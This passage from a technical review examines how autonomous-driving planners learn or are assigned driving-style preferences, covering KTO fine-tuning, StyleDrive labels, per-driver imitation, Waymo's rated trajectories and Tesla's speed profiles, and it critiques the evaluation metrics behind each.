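The researchers then divide the trajectories into groups. In each scene they take the quarter of the candidates closest to the human driver's trajectory. Those with a reward above −0.6 are desirable, those below −1.0 are undesirable, and the rest serve as a reference. Let r be the log of a trajectory's probability under the planner in training, minus the log of its probability under a frozen copy of the original. Let r₀ be the average of r over the reference group. Training increases

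1 / (1 + exp(−k(r − r₀))) for desirable trajectories, and

1 / (1 + exp(−k(r₀ − r))) for undesirable ones,

where k controls the sensitivity. Desirable trajectories become more likely relative to the reference group, and undesirable ones less likely. This method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, was designed for language models. It doesn't need matched pairs, so every labelled trajectory can contribute.

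Fine-tuning raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6, while human drivers score 94.8. But the benchmark multiplies the collision and road scores by the same combination of progress, time and comfort that appears in the reward, so almost the same formula labelled the trajectories and scored the results. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of what passengers like. The researchers also trained the planner directly on the reward during fine-tuning and did not test this without the preference step, so it is unclear how much the preferences helped.

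The labels can also come from people. Ren and colleagues derive labels from drivers' takeovers, and Chen and colleagues cite TrajHF, a 2025 method that fine-tunes a planner using human feedback.

### Style labels without asking the driver

Planners that take a style as an input need driving data with style labels. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 recorded scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative.

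They first used maps to sort the scenes into 11 types, such as intersections and merges. A vision-language model, which answers questions about video, added details such as whether there was a car ahead. Rules for each type of scene then produced a label from measurements such as speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles. The vision-language model produced a second label based on, for example, whether the car seemed to merge assertively. The final label was aggressive if either label was aggressive, conservative if both were conservative, and normal otherwise. People reviewed the borderline cases.

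This procedure makes false alarms more common. If each source mislabelled 10% of normal scenes as aggressive, and their mistakes were independent, the combined label would be wrong for 19% of them. The procedure also uses no input from the drivers, who might have described a scene labelled aggressive as ordinary.

Adding the style labels to one planner raised its style-adjusted NAVSIM score from 79.3 to 84.1. When the researchers gave the same planner the conservative label for every scene, it still scored 83.9, so nearly all of the improvement remained without the right style for each scene.

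In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the labels mostly reflect speed. In scenes labelled conservative, the median speed was 0.45 metres per second, and more than three quarters of these scenes were nearly stationary. A driver waiting at a red light would look conservative whatever their style. Once the researchers accounted for scene type, the labels explained only another 3.7% of the variation in how assertively people drove, and none of the variation in how close they came to others.

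Their alternative treats six existing planners as drivers with different styles. They train a small add-on for each one that makes a shared planner imitate it, and these add-ons can be scaled or blended without further training. The driving style can then be changed smoothly, but the styles come from other software, and someone still has to find out which blend a passenger wants.

### Fifty drivers and their imitations

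*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each driver separately rather than using style categories. Fifty people repeatedly drove four one-kilometre routes in CARLA, for a total of 55 hours. The benchmark is closed-loop, meaning the planner's actions determine what happens next in the simulation.

The researchers describe driving by the ten measurements that varied most between drivers. They compare two sets of drives using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. The style-match score is 1/(1 + MMD), so it equals 1 for a perfect match.

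Their own method trains a small network to predict the ten measurements from a trajectory. It then fine-tunes only the last part of the planner, so that the planner's trajectories match the driver's on those measurements. They compared this method with several alternatives, including behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions directly.

| Comparison | Style-match score |
|---|---|
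| One driver's drives with each other | .941 |
| Different drivers' drives | .681 |
| Behaviour cloning | .681 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | .659 |
| Preference learning | .680 |
| The researchers' method | .706 |

The first two rows are reference points for the others. Even the best method's driving was only slightly closer to the target driver's than another person's typically is. In the paper's main experiment, the same method averaged .680, up from .665 without personalisation, which is about 5% of the way from .665 to .941. Fine-tuning on aggressive, normal or conservative driving gave scores of .61 to .62, worse than no personalisation.

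These results are also not evidence against using preference learning to find out how people want to be driven, because the score measures how closely a method matches the driver. If a method correctly learned that someone wanted to be driven more gently than they drive themselves, it would score lower for driving that way.

In a separate study of 50 people, 76% preferred the personalised car to the unpersonalised one on one route and 72% on another. The study didn't include the other methods in the table. Personalisation also raised the car's general driving score from 58 to 70, so people may have preferred it because it drove better, even if it didn't match their style.

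### Trajectories rated by people

Some datasets do contain human judgements. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one released by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. It contains 4,021 clips of rare situations, such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control. Trained raters chose three possible trajectories for a critical moment and scored each out of 10. They deducted two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

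The software scores a planner by comparing the planner's trajectory with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. At speeds above about 40 km/h, a planner gets a rated trajectory's full score at five seconds if its position is within 7.2 metres of that trajectory lengthwise and 1.8 metres sideways. Beyond those distances the score drops quickly. A car 9 metres behind a trajectory rated 10 would get 5.6, and the lowest possible score is 4.

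Across 19 submitted planners, this score correlated only mildly with how closely they followed the recorded driving, so matching a recording is a poor substitute for human judgement. But the ratings measure good driving in general rather than one passenger's preferences. The raters followed fixed criteria that penalise overly conservative braking, even though a defensive passenger might like it. The tolerances are also wide enough that two cars can end up 14 metres apart and get the same score, and many passengers would notice that difference in a lane change.

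*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still uses the dataset, with 120 of its rated scenes for training and 358 for testing. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses another set, in which GPT-4 chose one trajectory from each pair and people checked its choices. The 862 pairs exclude any without a clear preference, which probably removes many of the cases where passengers' tastes would differ.

### Profiles in cars on the road

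Tesla lets owners choose a driving style directly. The manual page for its driver-assistance system, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles. Sloth stays under the speed limit, Chill tends to use slower lanes and makes few lane changes, and Standard follows the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max does both to a greater degree. The default is Sloth, and the car keeps the driver's last choice. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that the slow default lets new users build confidence before trying a more assertive profile.

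According to Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead of how far the car can depart from the speed limit. This makes the choice simpler but less precise. A profile combines speed with lane changes, so none of the five clearly suits a driver who wants to go fast and stay in one lane. Choosing one of five options also provides at most 2.3 bits of information. An advantage is that drivers make the choice themselves, after experiencing the result on real roads.

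### Who supplies the preference?

The word "preference" covers very different kinds of evidence in these systems.

| System or dataset | What determines the training signal | What the user contributes |
|---|---|---|
| *STAGE* | A formula for aggressiveness | A slider setting |
| *Drive My Way* | Recorded driving, and reward weights from GPT-5 and experts | A questionnaire and instructions |
| Chen and colleagues' planner | Benchmark rules and closeness to a human driver | Nothing |
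| *StyleDrive* | Rules and a vision-language model, with some human review | Nothing |
| Dong and colleagues' planner | Recorded driving | Their own driving |
| Waymo's ratings | Trained raters with fixed criteria | Nothing |

None of these systems learns from passengers saying which of two rides they prefer. Passengers can say what they want through the slider or the instructions, but the designers, or a language model, decided beforehand how the car should respond.

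### What disappears with the weights

The defensive passenger's weights, 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on gap, are easy to interpret, and a designer would notice if one had the wrong sign. The numbers in a *Drive My Way* vector can't be read this way. *PLAN-S* (2026) similarly argues that in style-aware planners, it is hard to inspect how the style affects the planner's view of the scene before the planner decides.

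These systems also don't represent uncertainty about the passenger's preferences. A questionnaire produces one vector and a slider one number, with no record of which other values would be plausible. The system therefore can't distinguish a well-supported estimate from a guess. The planner does assign each trajectory a probability of being chosen, but that probability doesn't measure how certain the system is that the passenger would want the trajectory.

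Without a belief, the car can't choose informative questions either. If the software assigns all probability to one vector, every question has an information gain of zero.

Preferences can still be learned with neural networks. When the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* chose its own questions, it did at least as well as the alternatives on most of 12 tasks, but much worse on two. None of the tasks involved driving, and the main experiments used simulated answers.

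Another option is for the network to propose trajectories and for explicit weights to determine the final choice. Chen and colleagues' planner is already close to this, since it predicts separate scores and combines them with fixed weights. Suppose a brisk trajectory scores 0.9 for progress and 0.5 for comfort, a gentle one scores 0.6 and 0.95, and both score 1 for time to collision. With the standard weights of 5 for progress and 2 for comfort, the brisk one wins by 0.88 to 0.83. For a passenger with these two weights swapped, the gentle one wins by 0.91 to 0.78. The car could keep a probability distribution over these weights and update it through comparisons, while the collision and road scores stayed the same for everyone.

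The scores would need improvement first. Every planner that Chen and colleagues compared scored between 99.8 and 100 for comfort, so the benchmark's comfort measure barely distinguishes one ride from another.
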